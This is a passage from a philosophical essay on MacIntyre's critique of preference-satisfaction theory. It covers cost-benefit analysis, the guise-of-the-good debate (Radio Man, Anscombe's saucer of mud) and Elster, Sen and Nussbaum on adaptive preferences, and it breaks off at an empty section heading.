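Skidelsky illustrates the rest of the argument by comparing two workplaces. One is a painters' workshop in fourteenth-century Florence, whose members aim together at beauty of form and colour and at fidelity to life. They welcome profits and prizes as signs of recognition or as a way of keeping the workshop open. Apprentices learn to value the goods of painting and to rank them neither too high nor too low. If the training works, they come to reason as Aquinas describes about what to do.

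Writing good advertisements also takes wit, imagination and an understanding of other people. But an advertising agency exists to sell its clients' products and to make money. The partners may all want the agency to make money, but each wants it for his own sake. So, Skidelsky argues, the agency can't educate anyone's desires as the workshop does, and people who work there will usually deliberate as Hume describes. Skidelsky's example is Don Draper, the creative director in the television series *Mad Men*. After a tobacco company drops his firm, Draper writes to the newspapers denouncing tobacco, but only to attract clients who oppose smoking.

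Skidelsky admits that he has idealised both workplaces. Florentine painters worked for paying patrons, and many copywriters care more about a good line than about the client's sales. Matthew Sinnicks argues in *Moral education at work* that MacIntyre's concept of a practice is flexible enough to include productive and profitable activities. If so, the contrast is between two ways of working, and both can occur in the same office or the same person. Ana works in the first way at rehearsals and perhaps in the second when she sends a substitute to a concert and takes the studio job.

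The preference maximiser in this argument is also narrower than the one in decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require people to compete, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't affect their theorem. It applies to the psychological claim that people everywhere act to satisfy preferences they simply find themselves with, and to economists who model families and schools as collections of people doing so.

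### Cost-benefit analysis in the power company

MacIntyre studied one of the institutions that teach this habit long before his last book. His essay *Utilitarianism and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1977) appeared in a volume on values in the electric power industry. In cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adds up the expected gains and losses from each option, usually in money, and picks the option with the best balance. MacIntyre regarded this as utilitarianism in bureaucratic form, and argued that nobody can begin the calculation without making several judgements that the utilitarian principle doesn't supply.

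Suppose a power company compares damming a valley with building a coal plant. Someone has already decided which options to compare, and may have left out subsidizing home insulation. Someone must also decide whether to use the valley families' estimate of the loss or the average customer's, and how to weigh the loss of a home against cheaper electricity. The company must then choose how far ahead to look and how heavily to count the future. The discount rate alone could reverse the result, because a coal ash cleanup that will cost $100 million in fifty years counts as about $9 million today at a rate of 5% a year, but about $61 million at 1%.

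A utilitarian can say that in principle the company should consider every option, every person and all future time. No company can do this, so its managers limit the calculation, usually by taking the limits from the organisation's existing aims without discussing them. MacIntyre later made the manager one of the central characters of *After Virtue*, and McMylor describes how ideas of utility and effectiveness support the manager's authority. A good manager learns to find the cheapest means to a goal and to treat choosing the goal as someone else's responsibility.

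Economists can meet much of the objection by stating their assumptions and testing how much the answer depends on them. Wolff offers a "highly qualified defence" of both utilitarianism and cost-benefit analysis as decision procedures, not as moral theories. He compares them to a powerful but destructive technology that people should use only under safe conditions. This seems a fair response to the 1977 essay, but it concedes MacIntyre's main point, since people can't use the calculation to work out when it is safe to use.

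### Does the sociology cut both ways?

Commercial life may make Hume's account of action tempting, but that doesn't show the account is false. Skidelsky adds that if Hume's theory expresses the society of his time, then presumably so does Aquinas's. MacIntyre can't simply exempt his own side, because he kept from Marx, after about two decades of activity in Marxist groups, the idea that every moral philosophy belongs to some social order. In *After Virtue* he wrote that "morality which is no particular society's morality is to be found nowhere", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

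He replies, in Skidelsky's account, that the kind of cooperation Aquinas's theory presupposes is basic and universal, while the kind Hume's presupposes is local and depends on it. Even people who talk like preference maximisers act like Thomists in much of their family life and at work. Capitalist firms survive partly on small networks of goodwill that they did nothing to create. MacIntyre also remarks that Becker's theory of marriage seems plausible because many modern couples do live by it, though such marriages usually end in divorce.

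This reply is most convincing about childhood. Everyone learns to talk and to keep bargains from people who don't charge for each lesson, so every preference maximiser has depended on people who did not bargain with him. But Becker could answer that devoted parents are also satisfying a strong preference for their children's welfare. The remark about divorce is an empirical claim and needs the kind of evidence Becker sought for his own predictions.

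MacIntyre's history is also open to question. He contrasts modern moral argument, which never ends, with an older culture whose members shared standards for settling disputes. Chappell (2008), in *Utopias and the Art of the Possible*, doubts that people ever shared such standards. As MacIntyre (2008) summarises the objection in his response, Chappell asks "When was it ever otherwise?" and cites the assemblies of classical Athens and revolutionary France.

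The sociological argument is still useful because it weakens one common reason for believing the preference theory. If people in markets and offices have learned to behave as the theory describes, their behaviour is poor evidence that people would behave that way everywhere.

### Bad practices and mere conventions

Some of the most admired opera singers in eighteenth-century Italy were castrati, men castrated as boys to preserve their high voices. They trained for years under teachers with exacting standards, and their singing had beauties that listeners could not find elsewhere. Their singing seems to fit MacIntyre's definition of a practice. Yet people could use the standards of singing to judge only how well a castrato sang, not whether anyone should castrate a boy to produce such a voice. MacIntyre's insistence that beginners defer to experienced practitioners makes the problem worse,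 because those practitioners had the most reason to defend what had been done to them. *After Virtue* allows that some practices may be evil, though MacIntyre doubted that torture, for example, was a practice.

Chess raises a different difficulty, because its standards are objective even though its rules are conventional. The queen was one of the weakest pieces on the board until players changed the rule in the late fifteenth century, and the old rule was not a mistake. Under either rule, however, a losing move loses whatever anyone thinks of it. Advertising also has objective standards in this sense, since a slogan either sells the product or doesn't. Critics who accuse MacIntyre of conventionalism say he has shown only that people who take up a practice accept its standards, not that anyone has good reason to take it up. Laidlaw (2016) observes that virtue ethics appeals to anthropologists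 partly because it treats character as the product of social processes that change with history. This should worry an Aristotelian who thinks that some characters are better than others.

People take part in many practices and have to fit them into one life, so MacIntyre does not rely on practices alone. He thinks people understand that life as a story. Maletta (2025), in *MacIntyre and the Conflicts of Corporate Modernity*, emphasises MacIntyre's claim that people live such stories before they tell them. On this view, Ana would ask what the office job would mean given the life she has led, and who she would become by taking it. This is a sensible way to approach the choice, and it may reveal when the parts of a life, like Draper's, have little to do with each other. But a person can also build a unified life around a bad aim. For example, a singing master who spent forty years finding and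 training castrated boys could easily have told his life as a single story.

MacIntyre also appeals to tradition, by which he means a long-running argument and not obedience to the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, for him, a tradition in good order includes continuing debate about what it means and how to improve it. MacIntyre rejects parts of Aristotle that he blames on the prejudices of Athenian and Macedonian elites. So Aristotelians can correct Aristotle, but it is not obvious by what standard. If they rely only on what the tradition already accepts, they may never question its deepest prejudices, and if they bring in a standard from outside, they need to say where it comes from. In later books MacIntyre answered that people sometimes find that a rival tradition explains their own failures better than they can. This can happen only if they recognise the failures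 as failures.

MacIntyre's best reply concerns how people reason together. He cites Aristotle's remark that we deliberate with others on important matters because we don't trust ourselves to be certain. Aquinas adds that one person tends to notice some aspects of a case at the expense of others. But deliberation corrects people's errors only if nobody bullies or deceives the rest, so MacIntyre holds that the participants must be unconditionally committed to telling the truth, keeping their promises and not harming the innocent. He identifies these commitments with precepts of the natural law, which for Aquinas is the part of morality that people can know by reason. According to Maletta, MacIntyre thinks people already rely on these precepts whenever they reason well within a practice, even if they have never heard of natural law.

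Any group that wants to learn the truth by discussion needs commitments like these, so they are more than local conventions. They also let people criticise a practice from within, since a commitment not to harm the innocent rules out castrating boys. But it is easier to show that people in the discussion must be honest with each other than that they must treat outsiders well. The citizens of Athens could debate frankly among themselves while owning slaves who had no vote. MacIntyre adds that such deliberation needs small communities without great inequalities of wealth and power, and accepts that they are incompatible with the dominant institutions of modern societies. That leaves most people with few places to test their desires as he recommends.

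MacIntyre offers a standard that is independent of any particular practice. In *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* he lists at least eight goods that he thinks would be hard to exclude from a good life in any culture. They include health, freedom from destitution, family, friends, education, rewarding work, time for activities that are good in themselves, and the ability to order one's life and learn from one's mistakes. A practice that destroys these goods for the people it affects is bad on this account, however excellent its products.

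The list is plausible, though a preference theorist could accept all of it as a list of what almost everyone wants. To show that these things would be good even for someone who didn't want them, MacIntyre has to appeal to what human beings need to flourish. Some Thomists think he says too little about this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, they question whether he is a Thomist, because he emphasises what Aquinas wrote about human action but refuses to base moral knowledge on a metaphysics of human nature.

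## Does wanting something give a reason to pursue it?

MacIntyre's argument against Hume's followers starts from the claim that a desire explains an action only if we can see some good in what the person wants. If people can want things without seeing any good in them, their desires involve no judgment that experience could correct, and it is harder to say what people would learn from an education of desire. Another question is whether Ana's wish to play Beethoven's late quartets is itself a reason to play them, or whether her reason is something about the music and the wish is only her response to it.

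### Two accounts of wanting

Humeans typically hold that a desire needs no prior judgement that its object is good, and that a desire can itself give someone a reason to act. One common version of this view defines desire by what it leads people to do. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, quote Robert Stalnaker's definition that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If Ana wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, she will tend to open the fridge, whether or not she judges that having a beer would be good.

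In this dispute, a reason is something that counts in favour of an action, not just something that explains it. Lack of sleep may explain why Ana snapped at the viola player, but it doesn't count in favour of snapping. Humeans think a desire can both explain an action and count in favour of it.

Aquinas held the rival view, known as the guise of the good, that whatever a person desires or intentionally does seems good to her in some respect. Francesco Orsi explains in his survey *The Guise of the Good* (2015) that "good" here stands in for more specific merits, such as being pleasant, beautiful or the lesser evil. The merit need not be moral, and Tenenbaum (2013) points out in *Guise of the Good* that even a psychopath may pursue only what seems good to him. But the apparent goodness has to explain the desire. Hobbes's version of the thesis is trivial because he explained goodness by desire.

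Jonathan Dancy, whom Smithies and Weiss also quote, argued that desires themselves don't give us reasons. If an action is silly, he thought, wanting to do it doesn't make it any less silly. The Humean view is more plausible for small matters of taste. If Ana wants pistachio ice cream rather than vanilla, it is hard to find any reason for her to order it except that she wants it or will enjoy it.

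### A saucer of mud and a room full of radios

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. She thought we would try to find out what he saw in it, and that if he insisted there was nothing, we could not take him seriously. He must give what she called a desirability characterisation, a description of the mud that shows what is desirable about it. According to Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), Anscombe required that the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", though the mud need not have it. A man who wrongly believes that mud will cure his rheumatism passes this test, because health is a real good.

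Tenenbaum thinks the example is hard to assess, because people want to do things or want things to happen, and a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs. We can repair it by supposing that the man wants to hold the saucer. But Humeans can then say that his desire is merely very odd.

Warren Quinn's example, from 1993, is harder to dismiss because it grants that the man acts. Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want music or news, or to hear anything at all. Philosophers call this character Radio Man. His behaviour is no mere reflex, Smithies and Weiss add, since he will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. The argument that Quinn builds on the case goes roughly like this:

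1. Suppose that wanting something is just being disposed to pursue it, and that wanting something for its own sake gives a person some reason to pursue it.
2. Radio Man is disposed to turn on radios, and not as a means to anything else.
3. So he has some reason to turn on radios.
4. But he has no reason at all to do so. His disposition helps to explain what he does without making it sensible.
5. So a mere disposition to pursue something doesn't give a reason to pursue it.
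6. What Radio Man lacks is the thought that turning on radios is good in some way, or leads to something good.
7. So a desire can make an action reasonable only if it involves such a thought.

A Humean might reject the fourth step. Mark Schroeder has suggested that people have some reasons, such as a reason to eat their car, that are so weak that mentioning them would be misleading, and Radio Man's reason could be one of these. This reply would be more convincing if his disposition were weak. But he might cross town at midnight to turn on a radio, and if stronger desires give stronger reasons, he then has a strong reason to go.

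Smithies and Weiss defend the fourth step with a general principle. In the sense of "reason" that concerns them, a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. Radio Man can learn about his disposition only by watching what he does, and even then he finds nothing in it that counts in favor of turning on a radio. Not everyone will accept the principle, but the verdict about Radio Man is plausible without it.

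The sixth step is much less secure. Radio Man doesn't think turning on radios is good, but he also doesn't enjoy it, look forward to it or find the idea appealing, and any of these might be what he is missing.

### Wanting what seems bad

Critics of the guise of the good usually begin with people who want things they think bad. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan cries after his defeat, "Evil be thou my Good." David Velleman argued in 1992 that Satan cannot mean he will start judging evil things valuable, since he would then be "just another well-intentioned fool". Michael Stocker had argued in 1979 that ordinary people resemble Satan in some moods, and may set out to humble or harm themselves out of guilt, shame or self-disgust. *The Guise of Reasons* (Gregory 2013) describes Jeff, who quarrels with his partner and then badly wants to destroy the project he has spent much of his recent life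 on.

Stocker also mentioned depression, in which people judge many things to be good but want none of them. This is evidence only against the converse thesis, that people want whatever they judge to be good. Defenders of the guise of the good need not accept that thesis.

Some defenders of the guise of the good look for a further good, and suggest that perhaps Satan values his liberty. Gregory objects that this makes Satan too much like everyone else, since most people value liberty and he would only give it more weight. It is also hard to say what good Jeff sees in wrecking his own work. He might want relief, but he may expect to feel worse. Joseph Raz instead treats Satan as an exception, whom we understand because he exactly reverses the normal pattern. Gregory thinks this gives up too much. The guise of the good is appealing partly because desire seems to aim at the good as belief aims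 at the truth. Nobody can believe something because it is false, so the comparison is weaker if Satan can want something because it is bad.

Tenenbaum prefers to treat desires as appearances, which can conflict with what we believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. Gary Watson described a squash player who wants to smash his racket into the face of the opponent who has just beaten him, though he sees no value in doing it. On Tenenbaum's account, hitting the opponent appears good to the player even though he believes it isn't. This is plausible for flashes of anger but riskier as a general defence of the thesis that we want only what appears good to us. If our only evidence that something appeared good to a person is that he wanted it, no desire could ever count against the thesis. Economists face the same difficulty when they say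 that people always do what they most prefer.

We can keep Anscombe's point about the mud without saying that Jeff sees good in destruction. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, argues that human desires respond to what human beings naturally find attractive, much of which is neither good nor apparently good. People in a rage are attracted to smashing things, but nobody is attracted to owning a saucer of mud without some further story. Yao takes the idea of natural attractions from Aristotle and agrees with Anscombe that desires are intelligent responses to the world, not blind impulses. Yao's account explains the examples at least as well as the guise of the good does. But an Aristotelian who accepts it can no longer argue that Jeff's desire is mistaken by its own standard, and has to criticise it by some other one.

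### Acting on a bare "should"

Tenenbaum sets out a more general argument by Kieran Setiya against the guise of the good. People sometimes act on considerations that don't show their action to be good. A man may therefore act because of a certain fact even though that fact doesn't make his action good in any way. Setiya sees no reason why the man could not believe this about himself. The man would then know why he was acting without seeing any good in it.

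Tenenbaum replies that two statements can be true together even if nobody could sensibly believe both, as in the standard example, "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." The reply shows that Setiya needs a further premise, but not that the man Setiya describes is impossible.

Setiya also doubts that seeing an action as good makes it more intelligible. Raz remarked that he could not choose to have coffee because he loves Sophocles. Setiya imagines someone explaining a woman's coffee-drinking this way. If the person adds that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee, we understand her no better than before.

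Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, describes a real case that seems to support Setiya. One night a man called Dave saw a car coming down a quiet street, and it struck him that he should kneel in front of it. This seemed to make perfect sense, so he knelt. The driver stopped in time and asked what he was doing, and Dave had no idea. Twenty-five years later he still could not explain it.

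Boswell concludes that the person must see some specific kind of good in the action, and not merely think of it as "good" or as something they "should" do. If the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, her theory of honour is strange, but we can understand why she drinks it. If Dave had thought that kneeling would save five children tied to the road, we would understand him too. Boswell compares action with belief. "Because it is true" is no reason to believe something, since it only repeats the claim, and "because it is good" is equally empty as a reason to act.

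This is a good answer to the Sophocles example, and it fits MacIntyre's view that people learn about particular goods, such as those of chess, rather than about goodness in general. But it supports a narrower thesis than the one Aquinas held. Boswell is discussing what people do for a reason, and on this account Dave knelt deliberately but for no reason. Boswell also hasn't shown that only a specific good could make an action intelligible, since Yao could say that honouring a hero and saving children also naturally attract people.

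### Williams's extra step

The English philosopher Bernard Williams made a simpler objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, finds three arguments for this in one paragraph of the book.

Calling something good implies, however vaguely, that other people could recognise it as good, and people often want things without supposing this. A defender of the view that we see whatever we want as good might reply that "good" here means "good for me". Williams answers that "good for me" refers to a person's longer-term interests, while many wants are for something here and now. If Ana wants to kick a pile of leaves, she need not think that anyone else should approve or that her life will go better for it.

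The remaining argument concerns someone who sees value in only one of the things he desires. Orsi's example is a man devoted to a celibate spiritual life who also wants sex. We can make sense of him seeing no value in the sex he wants. But if every desire presents its object as valuable, he must see some value in it, and so he can't find value only in his spiritual life.

Defenders can again reply that sex only appears good to the celibate man and that he doesn't judge it to be good. Orsi thinks this reply fails because a conflict between an appearance and a judgement of value would still be a conflict within the man's values. But this doesn't seem to follow, since someone who knows that a stick in water is straight doesn't partly believe it is bent just because it looks bent. Likewise, the celibate man could place no value on sex, however good it appears to him.

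The example of the leaves is harder to answer. Orsi allows that a defender could set such cases aside if the guise of the good turned out to be the best overall theory of action. He also mentions a looser version, on which a person must see good in some of the things she wants but not all of them. That version would be enough for much of what MacIntyre says, because he cares about the desires around which people organise their lives, not whether Ana sees anything good in kicking leaves.

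### From goods to reasons

Gregory proposes to keep the idea behind the guise of the good but drop the word "good". His weaker thesis, which he calls the guise of reasons, is that people want to do only what they believe they have some reason to do. Some of his examples involve duty. Dancy imagines promising his children that he will tie his right shoelace first on alternate days if they do their homework without fuss. He may think he ought to keep the promise, and want to, while seeing no value in tying one lace before the other. Raz describes a miner who votes against closing his colliery on principle alone, with no hope of saving it.

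The same change helps with perverse desires. Satan can believe that he has reason to promote what is bad. Jeff can think it somehow fitting that his project should go, without thinking it would be good. Gregory suggests that a man who slaps the bathwater and says "I am a fish" acts for a reason too weak to be worth mentioning.

Gregory also applies this to Watson's example of a mother who wants to drown her bawling baby in the bath. He says she believes she has a reason to do it, which is that it would stop the noise, but the reasons against are so much stronger that she would never admit to having one. With this reply, the guise of reasons begins to look as hard to refute as the guise of the good did. Orsi adds that the guise of reasons may not escape Williams's objection either, since someone who claims to have a reason seems to expect others to acknowledge it.

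Aristotelians who accept Gregory's thesis must give up the claim that people want only what they think is good in some way, because Jeff may think he has a reason to destroy his work without thinking that any good will come of it. But they keep the claim they most need against the Humean, that people can be wrong about whether they have a reason to do what they want. If Jeff wants to destroy his project because he thinks he deserves to lose it, he may be wrong about what he deserves.

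### Being disposed and being attracted

Desire theorists can give a good answer to Radio Man by denying that he wants anything in the sense that matters. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk in the country after a morning's work. A note arrives from an acquaintance in deep depression, and Gosling goes to sit with him instead. He says afterwards that he didn't want to visit the man at all. This is plainly true in one sense of "want", but false in another, since he went voluntarily and could have gone for his walk.

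Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses. A person has a behavioural desire for something if she is disposed to try to get it, and the strength of the desire depends on what she would choose over what. She is genuinely attracted to something if it appeals to her and she views it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction counts towards well-being. Radio Man has only a behavioural desire to turn on radios, so on this view doing so does him no good. Heathwood adds that if it did him good, he would have a reason to do it, so a desire theorist should expect Quinn's verdict that he has no reason.

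The distinction also improves the desire theorist's account of self-sacrifice. Suppose Ana turns down the insurance job out of duty to the other players, although the job appeals to her and another season with them doesn't. In the behavioural sense she does what she most wants, but she gives up what attracts her and so makes a sacrifice. We can see this without adding up the satisfactions of the rest of her life. If she would be delighted for the other players and ashamed to leave them, staying may be best for her, as Heathwood accepts.

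Heathwood's view may exclude too much. He argues that winning at chess does no good to a completely dispassionate being that plays to win but would not mind losing. That is plausible if the being is like a chess computer, but many of people's deepest commitments involve little enthusiasm on an ordinary day. Ana may feel little about the quartet while she practises scales. Smithies and Weiss allow for this by counting dispositions to feel attracted as well as the feelings themselves. Similarly, someone who hates tomatoes has a reason to avoid them at the salad bar even when she is deep in conversation and isn't thinking about how they taste.

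The change would create a problem for economists, because people's choices reveal their behavioural desires, while attraction is harder to measure. Heathwood admits this, but rightly says that it is no evidence against his theory. Under the change, the utilities that decision theorists derive from choices between gambles would fail to measure how well people's lives go, even for a perfectly consistent person who cares only about herself. In another of Heathwood's examples, a smoker spends a month resisting cigarettes for the sake of his health, and is miserable even though he gets what he would choose at every moment.

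### Whether attraction presents its object as good

Heathwood's distinction deals with Radio Man, but it leaves open whether Quinn was right about what the man lacks. To test this, suppose the thought of turning on a radio comes to appeal to him for its own sake, but he still doesn't believe there is anything good about it. Smithies and Weiss hold that he now has a reason to do it. They also hold that the man in Donald Davidson's example, who has a yen to drink a can of paint, has a reason to drink it, although the prospect of being sick easily outweighs that reason.

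They argue that a belief about value is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a reason to pursue something. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food, though it may be unable to form beliefs about value. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, even though Huck believes that morality requires him to turn Jim in. And if Radio Man came to believe, completely irrationally, that turning on radios was valuable, he would have no more reason to turn them on than before.

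These examples count against Quinn's claim that a desire needs a thought about goodness before it can make an action reasonable. They leave open that attraction involves evaluation, as Smithies and Weiss think it does. Things that attract a person appear to her in a positive light, whereas vomiting doesn't appear that way to someone who feels an irresistible urge to vomit. Smithies and Weiss compare attraction with sight. Just as seeming to see a hand gives a person a reason to believe that there is a hand in front of her, feeling attracted to an action gives her a reason to do it and to believe that there is some value in it. This view is very close to Tenenbaum's version of the guise of the good.

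It also allows that attraction can mislead. The reasons Smithies and Weiss discuss depend on what a person has to go on, not on all the facts. In an example of Williams's, a man who wants gin has every reason to think his glass contains some, but it contains petrol. It is rational for him to drink it, though it would be very bad for him. Similarly, an Aristotelian can say that someone attracted to a worthless thing may have a reason to pursue it, given how it looks to her, and still gain nothing by getting it.

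Heathwood could reject the comparison with sight, and for some attractions he would probably be right. When Ana prefers pistachio to vanilla, she doesn't seem to be judging anything she could be wrong about. Her attraction to the quartet is different, because if she learned that it played badly and that audiences clapped out of pity, she would think she had been mistaken about it, not only that her tastes had changed. A preference theorist can say that her informed preference was never for *this* quartet. But the discovery matters to her because she was drawn to the quartet as something good, and a theory based only on what she would want if she knew more leaves this out.

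When people see what attracts them as good, the first claim of the preference-satisfaction package, that people act to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, misdescribes their aim. Ana is trying to play well, and the satisfaction of her desire is just a result of succeeding. The third claim, that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her life go well, also becomes harder to defend. If Ana wants to play because playing already seems good to her, it is odd to add that playing is good for her only because she wants it. Both could still be true, since people might see goodness in things that have none until somebody wants them. The guise of the good is a thesis about how things appear to people who want them, so an Aristotelian still needs a separate argument that some of these appearances are true.

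If attraction is only a liking and involves no claim about its object, the third claim survives in Heathwood's form but no longer fits with the first. In the behavioural sense of "want", people always do what they most want, because acting voluntarily is enough to count as wanting, but on Heathwood's view satisfying such wants does not in itself benefit them. Satisfying their attractions does benefit them, but people often act against their attractions, as Gosling did when he gave up his walk. An economist who infers what is good for people from their choices needs a single kind of desire that both explains what they do and determines what is good for them. Heathwood keeps the third claim only by denying that any one kind of desire does both.

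## Preferences shaped by circumstances and social practices

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. If someone then fences off the vine, a preference theorist has to say that the fox loses nothing, because it no longer wants the grapes. But it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) used the fable to ask why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have already adapted to what the society offers. MacIntyre's account of the preference maximiser as a social type raises a similar worry, since he thinks people learned to reason as preference maximisers in markets and offices.

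### How wants come to fit what is available

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to the available options without the person intending it. Suppose Ana's quartet breaks up, she takes an insurance job, and a year later she thinks chamber music was never worth the trouble. Her preferences now fit her options, but this could have happened in several ways, and Elster thinks some should worry us more than others.

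Ana may have learned something, perhaps that she likes office work, which she had never tried. Elster's sign of learning is that the new preference survives a return to the old circumstances. If another quartet invited Ana to join and chamber music at once seemed wonderful again, her year away had probably taught her nothing about its value. This sign is only rough, because addictions are also hard to reverse.

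Ana may instead have narrowed her own options on purpose, which Elster calls precommitment. If she sold her cello because she wanted to settle into the office and feared temptation, her preference came first and explains why she can no longer play, whereas an adaptive preference follows the loss of options. Real cases can involve both. Some people marry so that they won't leave each other on a whim, and others refuse to marry to be sure they aren't staying together only because they are stuck. Elster adds that a couple who marry to protect their love may later feel it only because they are married.

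In manipulation, unlike adaptation, someone else deliberately changes what a person wants. Elster thinks people are too quick to attribute the contentment of the oppressed to manipulation. Their contentment benefits their rulers, but the oppressed adapt because they find constant frustration unbearable. They may even invent an ideology that justifies their condition, though that doesn't mean they created the oppression itself.

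People can also change their own wants deliberately, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning. If Ana noticed how miserable she was and set out to find the insurance work interesting, she would be acting on a desire about her own desires. Adaptation, Elster says, happens "behind my back". He thinks the results usually differ too. A man in a mediocre marriage who plans his character learns to appreciate his wife's good points, while one who adapts dwells on the faults of the women who turned him down. Adaptation also tends to make people meeker than their circumstances require.

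Wishful thinking changes what people believe about their situation rather than how they value it. Ana is thinking wishfully if she tells herself that the quartet would have failed anyway. If she decides that playing Beethoven isn't worth the effort, she has changed her preference. When the fox calls the grapes sour, he may have formed a false belief about how they taste, or he may have stopped wanting them.

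### The labourer who moves to town

Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous preference, but he tentatively proposes a test. If a person strictly prefers x to y before her options change, she should not strictly prefer y to x afterwards. She may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she was indifferent between.

His main example is a farm labourer who moves to town. Suppose that he starts out ranking a smallholding above a factory job, and the factory above work on a mechanised farm. After the move, his ranking might change in either of these ways:

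| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the country | smallholding | factory | mechanised farm |
| In town, after character planning | smallholding and factory (tied) | | mechanised farm |
| In town, after adaptation | factory | mechanised farm | smallholding |

The planner passes the test because he has come to rank the factory equal to the smallholding, which is all he needs to be content with his new life. The labourer who adapts fails it in two ways. He now ranks the factory above the smallholding, which is more than contentment requires, and he has also come to prefer mechanised farms to smallholdings. Elster finds this second reversal plainly irrational, because the man can no longer have either kind of farm and so gains nothing from the change.

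Elster took the example of the labourer from Sen, who had argued that a reluctance to move need not mean a lasting dislike of the town. Elster replied that it matters why the dislike fades. If it fades because the man learns what town life is like, his later preference deserves more weight than his earlier one. But if he would prefer whichever of town or country he was living in, we can't use his rankings to judge where he would be better off.

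The test does not work well alone, because learning often reverses a strict preference. MacIntyre's seven-year-old, who at first prefers candy to chess but comes to prefer chess, would fail it. We would also have to ask whether he would prefer candy again if he could no longer find an opponent. Chess players who cannot find opponents usually miss the game, which suggests that they have learned to value it.

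The test is also too lenient. A girl who badly wanted to go to school, but stopped caring either way once her parents forbade it, passes the test because her preference has only weakened to indifference. If someone has had the same few options all her life, she has no second ranking to compare with the first. Elster does say that a small set of options should make us suspicious, especially if the person thinks the best of them is the best thing anywhere.

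### Learning to want little

Sen was most concerned about people who have always had few options. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) he described beggars, landless labourers and downtrodden housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies, because hoping for more would only make them unhappy. If we judge their well-being by how satisfied they are, we will miss how badly off they are.

Sen's best-known evidence came from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, since they were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The survey is good evidence that people's reports can be a poor guide to their condition. But it asked people about their health, not what they wanted, so it fits Elster's discussion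 of mistaken beliefs better than his discussion of preferences.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose work owes much to Aristotle, gave examples that bear more directly on preferences in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades without complaint, while men moved on to better-paid work closed to women. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband because she thought that abuse, though painful, was part of a woman's lot. Women near Mahbubnagar, in southern India, were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they were not angry about it until a government programme encouraged them to compare their lives with other people's. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain capabilities for everyone, such as being able to live in good health and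 get an education, whatever people have learned to want.

The philosopher H. E. Baber objected in 2007 that such women may have wanted better lives all along. If Jayamma knew that she would lose her job for complaining, her silence was the best option available and doesn't show that she was content. A preference theorist can then agree with Nussbaum that Jayamma was badly off, because many of her preferences went unsatisfied. This reply is strong where the only evidence is what a woman put up with, but it doesn't help with someone who has really stopped wanting anything better. The women near Mahbubnagar could fit either description, since the programme may have given them new wants or only their first reason to voice old ones.

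### Were people better off before the factories?

Elster himself objects less to the preference account of a person's good than Sen and Nussbaum do. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing, supposing that people's wants grew faster than their incomes. Their satisfaction might have totalled 100 before industrialisation and 80 afterwards, when they were richer but more frustrated. If they then had to go back, they would still have their new wants, and the total would fall to 50. A utilitarian who only counts how many people prefer each life has no answer, because people preferred the old life while they lived it and prefer the new one now. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must say that industrialisation was a mistake, since 80 is less than 100.

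Elster thinks this is unacceptable, because people who had stopped limiting their wants to what was available had gained autonomy. In his view, a large gain in autonomy can be worth a small loss of satisfaction. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought pre-industrial life was cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

Elster discusses a study of American soldiers that found more frustration over promotion in branches where promotion was more likely. The usual explanation is that frequent promotions raised excessive hopes, and a utilitarian might answer that we can ignore dissatisfaction based on such false beliefs. Elster suggests that frequent promotions may instead have released soldiers from sour grapes, so that men who had told themselves that rank didn't matter began to want it. He concedes that the two explanations are hard to separate and that this leaves a gap in his argument.

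Elster can accept that the contented villagers were better off. He says that release from adaptive preferences may be good for autonomy and bad for welfare. His argument therefore counts against the fourth claim of the preference-satisfaction package, that policy should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, but not against the third, that satisfying a person's preferences is what is good for that person. Rejecting the third claim because of adaptive preferences requires Sen's and Nussbaum's stronger view that someone who has learned to want little may be doing badly even when she gets what she wants.

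His remarks about the opposite tendency, wanting whatever one lacks, cause more trouble for the third claim. Suppose a man always cares most about whichever he has less of, bread or wine. He has half a loaf and one and a half bottles, and exchanges them for three-quarters of a loaf and half a bottle. He then accepts a quarter of a loaf and three-quarters of a bottle, and finally three-eighths of a loaf and a quarter of a bottle. Each exchange gives him what he prefers at the time, but he ends up with less bread and less wine than he started with. A preference theorist can say that his lasting preferences matter more than his momentary ones, but then has to explain which ones are lasting.

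### Sharing money in fifteen societies

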